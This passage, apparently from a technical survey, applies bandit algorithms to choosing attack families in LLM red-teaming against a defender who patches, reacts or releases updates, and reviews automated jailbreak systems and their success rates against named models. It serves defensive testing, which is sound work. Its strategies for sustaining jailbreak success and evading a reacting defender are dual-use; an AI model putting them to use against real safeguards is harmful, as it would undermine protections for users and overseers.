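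The formula for the batch length requires knowing V in advance. Wang (2022), in *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback*, points out that V is usually unknown and that a wrong value can make regret grow in proportion to T. A red team that works for the system's owner may have the release calendar, which can be more useful than V because the team can restart on the day of a release. But the calendar may leave out small changes to filters or settings, so the team also needs a way to detect changes from its own results.

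Wang describes a method by Wei and Luo that does this without knowing V. Alongside the main learning process, it starts short-lived copies that know nothing of the earlier results. In a typical setting, a stretch of 1,024 probes would contain about four copies that each last 64 probes and two that last 256. Whenever several copies are active, the shortest one picks the next probe. The method then applies two tests:

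- If a copy succeeds clearly more often than the main process thought possible, some family has probably improved.
- If recent successes fall well short of what the process predicted, a family it relied on has probably got worse.

When either test is positive, everything restarts. The regret is of the same order as when V is known, up to logarithmic factors.

A team will easily notice a drop in the success rate of its favourite attack family. At a true rate of 0.60, ten failures in a row have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so a team that relies on A will suspect a fix within a few dozen probes at most. A rise in D's rate doesn't affect the other families' results, so the team can discover it only by probing D.

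Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, separates the loss from this monitoring from the loss from estimating rates, and shows that the monitoring loss remains large even when a single probe reveals a family's rate exactly. As a rough calculation, suppose each monitoring probe loses g successes on average, and the team accepts a total monitoring loss of r over T probes. The team can then make r/g monitoring probes, which is enough to check each of n neglected families once every gnT/r rounds. If a neglected family becomes better than the favourite by g, the team may lose g per round until the next check, or about g²nT/r in total. Over a wide range of r, halving the accepted monitoring loss therefore doubles this possible loss. Zhang proves that no rule can avoid this trade-off in a class of problems with one hidden improvement.

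If the team in the running example used ten probes a week on D instead of B, it would expect about three fewer successes a week before the release, but it would have a fairly reliable alarm. The chance of four or more successes in the ten probes on D would be about 83% in the week after the release, compared with about 1% in an ordinary week before it.

### Information that expires

Windows, discounts, restarts and detectors all help the team estimate the current rates better. In *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) show that a good estimate isn't enough, because some information goes out of date before the team can use it.

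They target Thompson sampling, one of the most popular bandit rules. In every round, the rule draws a plausible success rate for each option from a probability distribution based on the results so far, then picks the option with the highest draw. Options with little data sometimes get high draws, so the rule tries them and collects more data. This works well when success rates are fixed, because old data still reflects them.

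Liu, Kuang and Van Roy construct a game with two coins in which this fails. The player tosses one coin per round and wins a dollar for heads. The steady coin lands heads 99% of the time, and the player knows this. The other is drawn from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. After each round, there is a 99% chance that a new coin from the bag replaces it. One toss reveals which kind of coin it is, but that coin will almost certainly be replaced before the next round.

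The best strategy is to toss the steady coin every time, which earns 99 cents a round. About half the time, Thompson sampling draws a value of 1 for the changing coin and tosses it, because 1 is higher than 0.99. Those tosses win about 50 cents on average, so Thompson sampling earns at most 75 cents a round. If there are many changing coins and only 1% of the coins in the bag always land heads, at least one changing coin gets a draw of 1 in almost every round, and earnings fall to 2 cents or less a round.

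Thompson sampling already assigns the correct probabilities to the changing coin, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The problem is that it gives up immediate reward for information that will be useless one round later. Adding a window, a discount or a change detector does not solve this.

The alternative that Liu, Kuang and Van Roy propose, predictive sampling, has three steps:

1. Draw a plausible sequence of future results for every option from current beliefs.
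2. Work out what each option should earn in this round if that future were true.
3. Pick the option with the highest figure.

Future tosses of the changing coin give very little information about the present coin, because almost all of them will use different coins. So the figure in step 2 stays near 0.5, well below 0.99, and predictive sampling never tosses the changing coin. If the coin were replaced only rarely, a run of future heads would mean the present coin is almost certainly good. The figure would then often come close to 1, and predictive sampling would explore. When nothing changes, predictive sampling makes the same choices as Thompson sampling.

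The same reasoning applies to a component that the defender is about to replace. Suppose the team learns in week 5 that the week 6 release will include a new input filter. Mapping the old filter's weaknesses now would help for only a few days, while probing the new filter in week 6 would inform every choice through week 10. In week 5, the team should explore parts of the system that will survive the release, such as the permissions around the model.

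A red team still has some reasons to probe the old filter. Outsiders can exploit a serious flaw until the release, and the defender may want to check that the new filter doesn't share it. The bandit model includes neither benefit, because it counts only successes and the information they provide about later rounds. Predictive sampling also needs a reasonable belief about how quickly each attack's success rate changes. A team with access to the defender's release plans could form one, but an outside attacker would mostly have to guess.

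### How current red-teaming systems choose

Recent automated red-teaming systems use several of the standard bandit rules, mostly in the versions designed for a fixed target. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe a system from Microsoft Research in which one model writes attacks and another judges the target's responses. CART divides possible failures into 12 risk categories, such as prompt injection and hallucination. It tests each category once and then mostly uses Thompson sampling to choose between them. For a category with n tests, f of which found a failure, it draws a number from the distribution

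Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

which centres near f/n and narrows as n grows. CART chooses the attack technique separately and largely at random, so it learns where a target is weak but not which technique works best.

In one run of 99 tests, the opening round of 12 found nothing. The first failure came on the thirteenth test, and CART then aimed 58 of the 87 tests after the opening round at just two categories. In a larger comparison, with Kimi K2.6 as the target, replaying stored benchmark prompts produced failures in 0–5.5% of tests, while CART's adaptive runs produced them in 8.1–77%. (These are rates of discovery by a search that seeks out weaknesses, not rates that users would meet.)

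It's unclear how much of the improvement came from Thompson sampling, because the replayed prompts did not come from an attack-writing model. With the same selection rule, the average failure rate ranged from 12.7% with the weakest attack-writing model to 57.8% with the strongest.

CART's counts cover a run's whole history and weight old results the same as new ones. Its other guide, a weakness score for each category, also averages all past tests. Both are sensible if the target never changes. But suppose such a rule had used 500 probes on family A at a success rate of 0.60 before the fix reduced it to 0.06. A's average would take about 294 more probes to fall to 0.40, the level of B. Those probes would produce about 18 successes, compared with about 118 if used on B. The actual switch would be gradual, because Thompson sampling chooses at random.

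Halving both counts every week would be a small change to CART's rule, but it would help a lot. A's average would then fall to 0.40 after about 57 probes. The counts for neglected categories would also shrink towards zero, which would widen their distributions and make the rule try them again. As in the two-coin game, the rule would still sometimes use probes to gain information that is about to go out of date.

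Zhang and colleagues designed CART so that runs can stop and resume, and they suggest operating it continuously. If a new version of the model came out during a pause, the old counts would carry over to it. They recommend new adaptive runs after retraining a model, which would amount to a restart, but CART has no rule that triggers one.

Their stability check also works only for a fixed target. With the strongest attack writer, the average cumulative failure rate was 57.7% after 225 tests and 57.8% after 285, which they take as a sign that the estimate had settled. But after many tests, a cumulative average changes slowly even if the target changes a lot. If a patch had stopped every attack after test 270, the average would still have been about 55% at test 285.

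*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) chooses between attack techniques, so its options are closer to attack families. It uses ten small add-ons to a language model, each trained to write attacks in one style, such as role play, slang or historical scenarios. The training rewarded prompts that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, and did not involve the target. A bandit rule then learns from the target's responses which style to use. Ziakas and colleagues tried a standard UCB rule and ε-greedy, which uses the most successful style so far 90% of the time and a random style otherwise.

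With ten attempts per request against GPT-4o, now an old model, UCB succeeded at least once on 93.3% of harmful requests and ε-greedy on 85.6%. With one attempt per request, ε-greedy did better, at 36.6% against 29.8%. Any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, so the successes probably included some useless answers.

Red-Bandit is more informative than CART about the value of selection, because Ziakas and colleagues tested its parts separately. Choosing well between attacks matters less when every available attack is fairly good. Against Llama-3.1-8B, random choice among untrained styles succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the bandit raised this to 50.9%. With the trained add-ons, random choice succeeded 55.8% of the time, and the bandit raised this only to 58.7%.

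They also suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose each target's weaknesses. But the two rules often chose different styles. Against GPT-3.5-turbo, ε-greedy used uncommon dialects in 71.3% of its attempts, while UCB's most frequent choice was historical scenarios, at 34.7%. Since a rule can settle early on any style that works, its most frequent choice isn't necessarily the target's main weakness.

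Red-Bandit defines regret by comparing its rule with one best style whose average reward never changes, so the definition assumes a fixed target. Under ε-greedy, every style keeps getting at least 1% of the attempts, which provides some monitoring, but if a style improved, its earlier results would still hold down its average. The ten add-ons are the resource-intensive part of the system, and they do not depend on the target. After a release, a team could keep them and restart only the bandit, using a few exploratory probes per style.

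*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different change, the arrival of new attacks. One agent reads recent research papers, writes code for promising attacks and tests them on a sample from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. If an attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, the agent revises it, and attacks that pass go into a library. A language model then chooses attacks for each test case, using a memory of how often each attack and combination of attacks has succeeded and how many queries it needed.

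On HarmBench, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 82% of requests against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 67% for the best competing method. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded on 28%, while no competing method exceeded 14%. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 69%, compared with 76% for one competing method, but that method needed 60,000 queries of preparation and AutoRedTeamer needed 82.

The memory keeps running success rates, and Zhou and colleagues describe no rule for giving old results less weight. Unlike a fixed formula, a language model could in principle take a release into account if told about it, but they did not test this. The 30% threshold for entering the library could also cause trouble when rates change. Unless the agent managed to improve it, an attack like family D, with a 10% success rate before the release, would not enter the library, and the agent would have no version of D to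 try when the rate rose to 50%.

The attack generator in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* combines about 50,000 harmful queries with about 13,000 tactics. Each instruction uses one query and two tactics, which gives more than 8 trillion possible instructions, far too many to keep a count for each. A small neural network therefore predicts success from a numerical summary of the text, so a result with one instruction also changes the predictions for similar ones. In each trial, the system assembles 500 random candidates, draws a Thompson-style score for each from the network's prediction and its uncertainty, and uses the candidate with the highest score.

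Over 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B, random combination succeeded 8.8% of the time. The bandit succeeded 15.5% of the time with a cautious setting, which explores more, and 45.0% with an aggressive setting, though the attacks that succeeded under the aggressive setting were more alike.

This system calculates uncertainty as if the target were fixed. Every trial adds to a running total of evidence that never decreases, and the uncertainty about similar instructions shrinks as the total grows. The network continues to learn, so its predictions can follow a change, but after thousands of trials the system will explore very little, even if a release has just made its experience obsolete. The blocklist of successful combinations also stops the system from retrying an old success to see whether a patch worked or a later release undid it.

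The same paper has the best evidence among the four systems on how useful old experience is against a changed target, although it studied transfer between models. A bandit trained on one model was frozen and used to attack another. An aggressive bandit trained on Mistral-7B succeeded 25.4% of the time against Llama-3-70B, compared with 45.0% for a bandit trained on Llama-3-70B itself. The transferred bandit's rate was still almost three times that of random combination. In the other direction, the transferred bandit succeeded 55.5% of the time against Mistral-7B, nearly the same as the 56.7% for one trained on that model.

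These results are evidence against discarding all earlier estimates after a release. Discounting old data, or restarting from the old estimates with much wider uncertainty, would keep some of the benefit. But the difference between two models only roughly resembles the difference between two versions of one system. Nobody had patched Llama-3-70B against the attacks that the bandit learned on Mistral-7B, whereas a defender who has read the red team's reports will fix the attacks that worked best.

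## Choosing attacks when reporting them gets them patched

A red team that reports its best attack usually loses it, because the defender patches that family of attacks. Some of the advice for restless change is wrong for this rested change. If success rates fall only because of the team's own reports, a month-old result on a family the team hasn't used since is still accurate, so a rule that discounts old results discards useful information.

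### Rotting bandits

*Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) defines a bandit problem in which each option's expected reward depends only on how many times the player has used it, and never rises with use. One example is an advertisement that becomes less effective the more often a user sees it.

They first consider an informed player, who knows in advance how every option will decay. This player should always pick the option with the most expected successes that week. To see why, we can treat each attack family as a pile of cards, where each card shows the expected successes from one more week of use. In the running example, the cards in A's pile show 60, 6, 6 and so on, because the defender patches A after the first week. B's pile starts with 40 and 4, C's with 30 and 3, and D's with 10 and 1. Each week the team takes the top card from one pile.

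*Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* (Heidari, Kearns and Roth) points out that the total depends on how often the player uses each option, not on the order. Here, an attack's expected successes never rise with use, so a high-yield use is never stuck behind a lower-yield use of the same attack. Choosing the attack with the most expected successes each week therefore gives the highest total. Over four weeks, moving through A, B, C and D yields 140 expected successes, while staying on A yields 60 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 78.

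Levine and colleagues prove the same point with an exchange argument. If a plan departs from the greedy rule, we can insert the best available use at the first departure, continue with the original plan, and drop the plan's last use to make room. The inserted use is worth at least as much as the dropped one, so the total cannot fall. Repeating the exchange turns any plan into the greedy one.

If every report leads to a patch, a bandit like the one Ziakas and colleagues built has no single best attack family to converge on.

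A real team doesn't know how the rates will decay. Without noise, this hardly matters. Heidari and colleagues show that a player who always chooses the option with the highest last reward loses at most about one use per option, the one that reveals a drop. With noisy results, the team has to average several attempts. Levine and colleagues propose a rule that averages the last M uses of each option, however long ago those were. In a simulation with 30,000 rounds, one option always paid 0.5 on average, and the other paid 1 for its first 7,500 uses and 0.4 afterwards. Their rule beat a standard UCB rule and its discounted and sliding-window versions in all 100 trials. One likely reason is that the discounted and sliding-window versions down-weight or drop old results as time passes, so they keep retesting the second option after its payoff has fallen.

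This rule's weakness is its fixed window. The rule begins by using every option M times, and for 1,000 probes on four families, the setting with the best guarantee makes M about 108. The opening round would therefore use 43% of the team's probes.

### RAW-UCB

Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, let the data choose the window. For each family, their rule, RAW-UCB, considers the last result, the last two, the last three and so on, back to the first. For each of these windows, it adds a margin to the average to get an upper confidence bound. The family's score is the smallest of these bounds:

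score(i) = minimum over h of (average of i's last h results + √(α log t / 2h))

Here t is the total number of probes so far, and α sets how cautious the rule is. This form of the margin applies when each result is either a success or a failure. The team then probes the family with the highest score.

Suppose the team has probed A 120 times, with 60 successes in the first 100 probes and, after a patch, one in the last 20. It has also probed B 50 times, with 20 successes. With α at 1.4, the value that Seznec and colleagues used in their tuned experiments, the bounds for A are roughly:

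| Results used | Average | Margin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 5 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Last 20 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Last 60 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| All 120 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The shortest window has too few results to be informative, and the longer ones include results from before the patch. The smallest bound comes from the 20 results since the patch, even though the rule was not given the time of the patch. B's score is about 0.67, so a team using the full record would still pick A, at 0.68, but RAW-UCB picks B.

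Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2019) had already shown, using a more complicated rule, that decay through use need not make learning much harder (*Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*). With K options and T rounds, the loss grows as √(KT), apart from a logarithmic factor, as it does with fixed rewards. RAW-UCB achieves the same rate. It also comes close to the best possible guarantee when all the decay is restless, without needing the variation budget or the kind of decay as inputs.

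All of this depends on rates never rising. If a family's rate can only fall, its past average is at least as high as its present rate, apart from noise. Every window then gives a valid upper bound on the next result, and the smallest bound is the most informative. If rates can rise, a past average may be lower than the present rate, so the bound can fail. Suppose D had 10 successes in 100 probes before the release, and its true rate is now 0.50. At the team's 500th probe, D's score would be at most about 0.31, so the team might not probe D again for a long time.

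Rules that can follow rising rates need something extra, such as random exploration, forgetting or a change detector. This addition can weaken a rule's guarantee. The main term in AdSwitch's guarantee, for example, is 56 times as large as RAW-UCB's.

### Patches that hit several families

In a rotting bandit, using one option doesn't change any other, but a patch can weaken attack families that the team never reported. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (Genalti, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) models this by linking options, so that using one also advances the decay of those linked to it.

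If the options form separate clusters and using any option affects its whole cluster, picking the currently best option is still optimal. RAW-UCB also still works, without requiring the clusters as input. This would apply to a red team if each patch closed one group of related attacks and didn't affect the other groups.

Overlapping links make the choice much harder. Suppose attack family Q succeeds 40% of the time, and families P and R each succeed 35% of the time. Q shares one weakness with P and another with R, but P and R share none. Each patch cuts the success rates of the reported family and every family linked to it to a tenth. A team that starts with Q gets 40 successes in the first week and at most 4 in the second, because the patch weakens all three families. A team that uses P and then R gets 70 over the two weeks.

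With three families, a red team can work this out by hand. But Genalti and colleagues prove that finding the best plan for arbitrary links is NP-hard, even for a player who knows all the rates and links, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They also prove that no learning rule can do well on all such problems. A red team would probably do better asking the defender which families a planned patch will affect than inferring the links from success rates.

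### Attacks that a release will remove

The greedy rule can also fail when some attacks disappear on a schedule. Suppose the team knows that a release at the end of week 1 will close C whatever the team does. The greedy order yields 60 from A, 40 from B, 10 from D and 6 from A again, for a total of 116. Using C first, then A, B and D, yields 140. The team can delay A and B because only its own reports will get them patched.

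This plan works because the team knows how long A and B will last. Seznec and colleagues prove that without such knowledge, every rule can lose a fixed share of the possible reward. Their proof uses two attacks over T rounds, with no noise:

- The expiring attack earns 0.5 a round until round T/2, when a release removes it.
- The durable attack earns 1 a round. In one version of the game, it works forever. In the other, the defender patches it after T/2 uses, and it earns nothing from then on.

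If the durable attack works forever, the best plan is to use it throughout, which earns T. If the defender will patch it, the best plan is to use the expiring attack for the first half and the durable one for the second half, which earns T/4 + T/2 = 3T/4. The greedy rule uses the durable attack first in both cases. When the defender patches it, the greedy rule earns only T/2, which is T/4 less than the best plan.

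No learning rule can avoid the problem, because the two versions give identical results for the first T/2 rounds. Suppose a team uses the expiring attack in n of those rounds. If the durable attack works forever, the team has lost at least n/2. If the defender patches it, the team has lost at least (T/2 − n)/2, because it used up the durable attack when it could have been using the expiring one. Splitting the first half evenly, with n = T/4, makes both losses T/8, and any other split makes one of them larger.

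Over 1,000 probes, the team can therefore lose at least 125 expected successes, and a longer campaign does not reduce the share lost. The team has to guess whether to save the better attack and use the expiring one now, or use the better attack while it still works. To decide, it needs to know how long the better attack will keep working as the team reports it, which a defender could largely settle by announcing how quickly it patches what the team finds. A release calendar wouldn't help, because the expiring attack disappears at the same time in both versions.

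Using an expiring attack first makes sense only if the team already knows it works. *Reducing Exploration of Dying Arms in Mortal Bandits* (2019) gives two rules for exploring options less as they near expiry, and the rules clearly increased total reward in experiments on public data from Yahoo.

### Retesting retired attacks

By the end of week 4 in the running example, the team has reported all four families and the defender has patched them. The best choice in week 5 is A, at 0.06, but the week 6 release raises D to 0.50. A team that stops testing families once they are patched will miss this increase.

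Retesting all four families with five probes each would take 20 of the week's 100 probes, which would produce only about one success if used on A. If D works again, the chance that all five probes on it fail is only about 3%. If the retest shows that D works, the other 80 probes will produce about 40 successes on D, compared with about 5 on A.

One success in five probes can happen even when a fix still works. If A's success rate were still 0.06, at least one of five probes would succeed about 27% of the time, so a single success calls for about ten more probes before the team reports a regression. Smaller regressions also take more probes to find. If the release undid half of A's patch and raised its rate to 0.33, five probes would all fail about 14% of the time. For a family whose rate rises only to 0.10, the team would need 29 probes to bring the chance of missing the regression below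 5%.

The natural time to retest an attack family is just after a release. Patches to other families are also a reason to retest, since they can weaken the defense against this one. The retest should include new variants, because saved attacks alone can miss a regression.

Retests also make RAW-UCB safer to use. It assumes that rates only fall, which may be roughly right between releases. When a retest shows that a family has recovered, the team can delete that family's earlier results so they no longer lower its score.

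### When to look for new attacks

So far the team has had four attack families, but a real team can also spend time inventing attacks or improving existing ones. Improvement is the reverse of rotting, since practice raises an attack's success rate. Heidari and colleagues show that if every option gets better with use, the best plan is to choose one and stay with it. Choosing whatever works best now can then be a serious mistake, because an option that starts badly may end up best.

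They also give a rule for when to drop an option, assuming that improvement slows over time. The rule compares an optimistic forecast for the option, which keeps improving at its latest pace, with a pessimistic forecast for a rival, which stops improving today. Suppose a new attack succeeds 20% of the time and has been gaining 2 percentage points a week, with ten weeks left. At 100 probes a week, the optimistic forecast is 310 successes. An established attack that stays at 40% would produce 400, so the team should stop refining the new one. The calculation ignores patches, which would stop the established attack from working as soon as the team reported it.

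Chakrabarti, Kumar and colleagues (2008), in *Mortal Multi-Armed Bandits*, study options that die. Their examples are online advertisements, which disappear when a campaign ends or its budget runs out. An option can die after a certain number of uses, much as an attack dies after enough reports, or it can die at a random time whether or not anyone uses it, as an attack may die in a release. New options are always available. The player tries a new one, keeps it until it dies if it is good enough, and otherwise discards it. The long-run average reward is:

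(E + q(L − 1)G) / (1 + q(L − 1))

E is the average reward of a new option, q is the probability that a new option is good enough to keep, G is the average reward of the options that are good enough, and L is the expected number of uses before an option dies. The formula counts one trial of each new option and, with probability q, another L − 1 uses of a good one. The player sets the threshold for "good enough" to maximize this average. No rule can do better in the long run, so the loss compared with always having the best living option may never shrink to zero.

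For a red team, let one use be a batch of 20 probes. Suppose one new attack in ten succeeds 60% of the time and the rest succeed 5% of the time. The best long-run success rate is about 35% if attacks last 11 batches on average, but 15% if they last only two. An attack is worth keeping when its own success rate is higher than this long-run rate. A team with an attack like C, which succeeds 30% of the time, should therefore drop it and search for a better one if patches are slow, but keep it if patches are fast.

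Searching for a strong new attack is worthwhile only if the attack lasts long enough to make up for the failed attempts. AutoRedTeamer's fixed 30% threshold for new attacks would therefore be too strict when patches are fast and slightly too lenient when they are slow.

Testing every attack is also wasteful when attacks have short lifetimes. In simulations with 1,000 options, Chakrabarti and colleagues found that a standard UCB rule did about as badly as random choice, because it spent nearly all its time exploring. The same rule did far better when they restricted it to a small random subset. The best subset size was between 4 and 40, depending on how long options lasted. A team with a large attack library and a fast-patching defender could likewise test only a small random subset of its attacks.

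Attacks may also wear out gradually, for instance if a classifier retrains every night on whatever the team sent that day. *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (Kim, Vojnović and Yun, 2022) combines gradual decay with an unlimited supply of new options. Each new option's success rate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each use lowers it by at most ϱ. The player keeps an option until the upper confidence bound on its success rate falls below the threshold 1 − δ, then draws another.

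A rough calculation gives the right δ when decay is fast enough to matter:

1. Finding an option within δ of perfect takes about 1/δ draws.
2. The option stays that good for about δ/ϱ uses, so the search costs about ϱ/δ² per use.
3. Using options that are up to δ short of perfect costs about δ per use.
4. The two costs balance when δ is about ϱ^(1/3).

If each use lowers the rate by 0.001, the team should replace an attack when its bound falls below 0.9. If decay is eight times as fast, the threshold falls to 0.8. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can do much better than this in the worst case. The loss per use never disappears because the team must keep searching. With a fixed set of options, the search eventually ends.

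Both models probably overestimate the supply of good new attacks, because they assume that new options are as good on average in the tenth month as in the first. A patch that stops a whole family of attacks also stops variants nobody has written yet, so a team that keeps searching the same families will find less and less.

### Where counting successes goes wrong

Most of these models reward the player for each success, as do many red-teaming systems, including Horal and colleagues' planner. Once reports lead to patches, that reward gives the team a reason not to report. In the running example, a team that used A for four weeks without reporting it would expect 240 successes and leave every flaw open, while a team that reported each family and moved on would expect 140.

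Success counts also undervalue retests. Five failed attacks from a patched family are good evidence that no large regression has occurred, which the defender wants to know, but they add nothing to the count.

Counting distinct flaws avoids rewarding repetition. Bubeck and colleagues designed a selection rule for this goal, Good-UCB, which uses the Good-Turing estimator. The estimator divides the number of flaws seen exactly once by the number of probes to estimate the chance that the next probe will reveal a new flaw. Suppose 100 probes on A succeed 60 times but find the same few flaws, only one of which has appeared exactly once. The estimated chance of finding a new flaw with A is then 1%. If 100 probes on D succeed only ten times but find six flaws that have each appeared once, the estimate for D is 6%. Good-UCB adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the highest total,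 so with equal numbers of probes it would choose D.

Discovery is itself a kind of rotting, since each find leaves fewer flaws to discover even if the defender patches nothing. If the families have no flaws in common, the greedy choice is again optimal for an informed player. Bubeck and colleagues also find that a poor choice does little lasting damage, because the player can still find a missed flaw later. But the delay matters for a red team, because an outsider may find the flaw first.

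The measure also depends on someone deciding when two successful attacks reveal the same flaw. Counting every rewording as a new flaw is the same as counting successes, while counting a whole family of attacks as one flaw gives the team no reason to check whether a patch also stops the variants.

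## Choosing attacks against a defender who reacts to past choices

A defender can react to a red team's habits as well as to its reports. For example, a defender with enough staff to watch only one attack family closely might watch whichever one the team used last week. Suppose the defender in the running example does this, with no patches and no week 6 release. Watching a family cuts that family's success rate to a tenth but leaves the other families unwatched. A family's success rate therefore drops after the team uses it and recovers after the team uses a different one.

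### EXP3

Adversarial bandit theory drops all assumptions about how rewards change. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, assume only that someone has fixed a sequence of rewards for every option in advance, and that this sequence may be as awkward as they like. Their rule, EXP3, is the one that Rexp3 keeps restarting. It gives each of K options a weight w(i), which starts at 1, and repeats three steps:

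1. Pick option i with probability p(i) = (1 − γ) × w(i)/Σw + γ/K.
2. Divide the reward by p(i) to get an estimate, and set the estimates for all other options to 0.
3. Multiply w(i) by exp(γ × estimate/K).

Dividing by the selection probability corrects for uneven sampling. If the rule picks a family only 5% of the time, each success counts as 20, so on average the estimate equals the family's true reward. The γ/K term keeps every family in use, in case its rewards rise later.

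Auer and colleagues prove that EXP3's expected total falls short of the best single option's by at most

2.63 × √(gK ln K)

where g is an upper limit on that option's total. For 1,000 probes on four families, the shortfall is at most 196 successes, with about 6% of the probes spread evenly at random. The loss per probe shrinks as the campaign gets longer, and the team doesn't need to know how much the rates vary.

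This guarantee depends on random choice. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) assumes an opponent who may know the player's rule and all its past choices, but must set the payoffs before seeing the current random draw. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that only randomised rules can have useful guarantees here. If a rule used no randomness, the opponent could predict its next choice and make only that option fail. The team would never succeed, even though one of its four families would have worked in at least three quarters of the rounds.

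### Ordinary regret and policy regret

EXP3's guarantee uses ordinary regret, which can mislead when the opponent reacts, as in the rigged casino. Write f_t(a₁, …, a_t) for the success rate in round t after the choices a₁ to a_t. The two kinds of regret against the best fixed choice y are:

- Ordinary regret: the maximum over y of Σ f_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, y), minus Σ f_t(a₁, …, a_t)
- Policy regret: the maximum over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y), minus Σ f_t(a₁, …, a_t)

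*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that the benchmark in ordinary regret describes an impossible situation, in which the player plays y but the opponent reacts to the choices the player actually made.

A team that always uses A against the defender who covers last week's family succeeds 60% of the time in week 1 and 6% of the time afterwards. The ordinary standard holds the defender's choices fixed, with A covered after week 1, so B would have succeeded 40% of the time every week. But if the team had always used B, the defender would have covered B instead, and the success rate would have fallen to 4% after the first week. A is therefore the best fixed choice, and always using it has zero policy regret.

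Even so, it is a poor plan. A team that alternates between A and B never uses the family the defender is covering, so it averages 0.50. The table compares three plans over ten weeks of 100 probes. A negative regret means the plan did better than its benchmark.

| Plan | Expected successes | Ordinary regret | Policy regret against fixed choices | Policy regret against any sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
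| Always A | 114 | 286 | 0 | 386 |
| A and B in two-week blocks | 286 | 44 | −172 | 214 |
| A and B alternating weekly | 500 | −170 | −386 | 0 |

Malik, Li and Singh (2022), in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, give a similar example with two options, each of which fails whenever the player repeats it. They use the term "complete policy regret" for regret against every possible sequence of choices. A claim of low policy regret means little without its comparison class, the set of plans that the benchmark includes, because a player can have zero regret against fixed choices and still do badly if every fixed choice is bad.

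A bad strategy can also have low ordinary regret. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe a player who keeps repeating an action that causes the opponent to make every option fail in the next round. The player gets no reward but has almost no regret, because no other option would have done better. A red team could do the same by repeating an attack so noisy that the defender shuts down the whole system.

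EXP3's guarantee is still useful against a defender who reacts. Auer and colleagues show that in a repeated game, its average payoff approaches the most that a player who knew the game could guarantee. Suppose the defender can cover only one family a week but can choose it by any method. A team that picks A, B and C at random, with probabilities of about 22%, 33% and 44%, will average at least 0.28 whichever family the defender covers. EXP3 would eventually do about as well without knowing the rates. Alternating between A and B averages 0.50 against a defender who reacts only to last week's attack, but 0.05 against one who notices the pattern and covers the next family in advance.

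### A defender who never forgets

No rule can guarantee low policy regret against every possible opponent, even when the benchmark includes only fixed choices. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an opponent who cares only about the player's first move:

1. Whatever rule the team uses, it must open with some family at least 1/K of the time. Call that family y.
2. If the team opens with y, the defender makes every attack fail from the second round on. Otherwise, every attack succeeds.
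3. A team that always used any other family would succeed in every round. The team's own rule loses everything with probability at least 1/K.

With four families and 1,000 rounds, the expected loss is at least about 250 successes, and it grows in proportion to the campaign's length. Ordinary regret is zero, because all families do equally well once the team has made its first choice. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) explain in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that the proof doesn't contradict published guarantees of order √T for EXP3 against "adaptive" opponents, because those guarantees concern ordinary regret.

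A milder reaction is enough to defeat EXP3. Arora, Dekel and Tewari consider an opponent who runs a copy of EXP3 on the player's results and sets the loss on each option equal to the probability that EXP3 will pick it. EXP3 drifts towards picking all options equally often, so with four families it keeps losing about a quarter of the possible reward. A team that always used A would lose a share that shrinks towards zero, because the copy would respond to A's losses by shifting probability to other families, which lowers the loss on A. An outside defender would struggle to run such a copy, but a defender who works with the red team may have the team's selection rule and full results.

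### Limited memory and block play

Choosing attacks is easier if the defender's memory is limited. A defender has memory m if the payoff in each round depends only on the attacker's current choice and the m choices before it. The defender who covers last week's attack family has a memory of one week.

For such opponents, Arora, Dekel and Tewari repair EXP3 by holding each choice for a block of τ rounds. EXP3 picks an option, the team uses it throughout the block, and EXP3 then receives the average result as if the block were a single round. If τ is greater than m, the policy regret against the best fixed choice is at most

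τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

where R(J) is the limit on the original rule's ordinary regret over J rounds. Each term has a practical meaning:

- τR(T/τ) is the cost of learning slowly. The rule makes only T/τ choices, and every bad one lasts τ rounds. For EXP3, this term grows as √(τT).
- Tm/τ is the cost of switching. For up to m rounds after each switch, the defender may still be reacting to the previous attack.
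- τ covers the rounds left over after the last complete block.

Longer blocks increase the regret from learning and reduce the regret from switching. The two balance when the block length τ is of order T^(1/3), and their sum is then of order T^(2/3).

If the defender reacts weekly, with four families and a memory of one week, the bound guarantees nothing until the campaign has lasted about 270 weeks, because until then it exceeds the number of weeks. Against an automatic defence that reacts within one probe, the same calculation gives about 270 probes, or less than three weeks of the team's budget. These are worst-case figures, and block play may do much better in practice.

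A team that knows the defender's memory length m can leave the first m results of each block out of the average, since they may reflect the defender's reaction to the previous attack. If the team also adjusts the block length, the regret bound grows with the cube root of m rather than in proportion to m + 1, so it doubles when the defender's memory is eight times as long.

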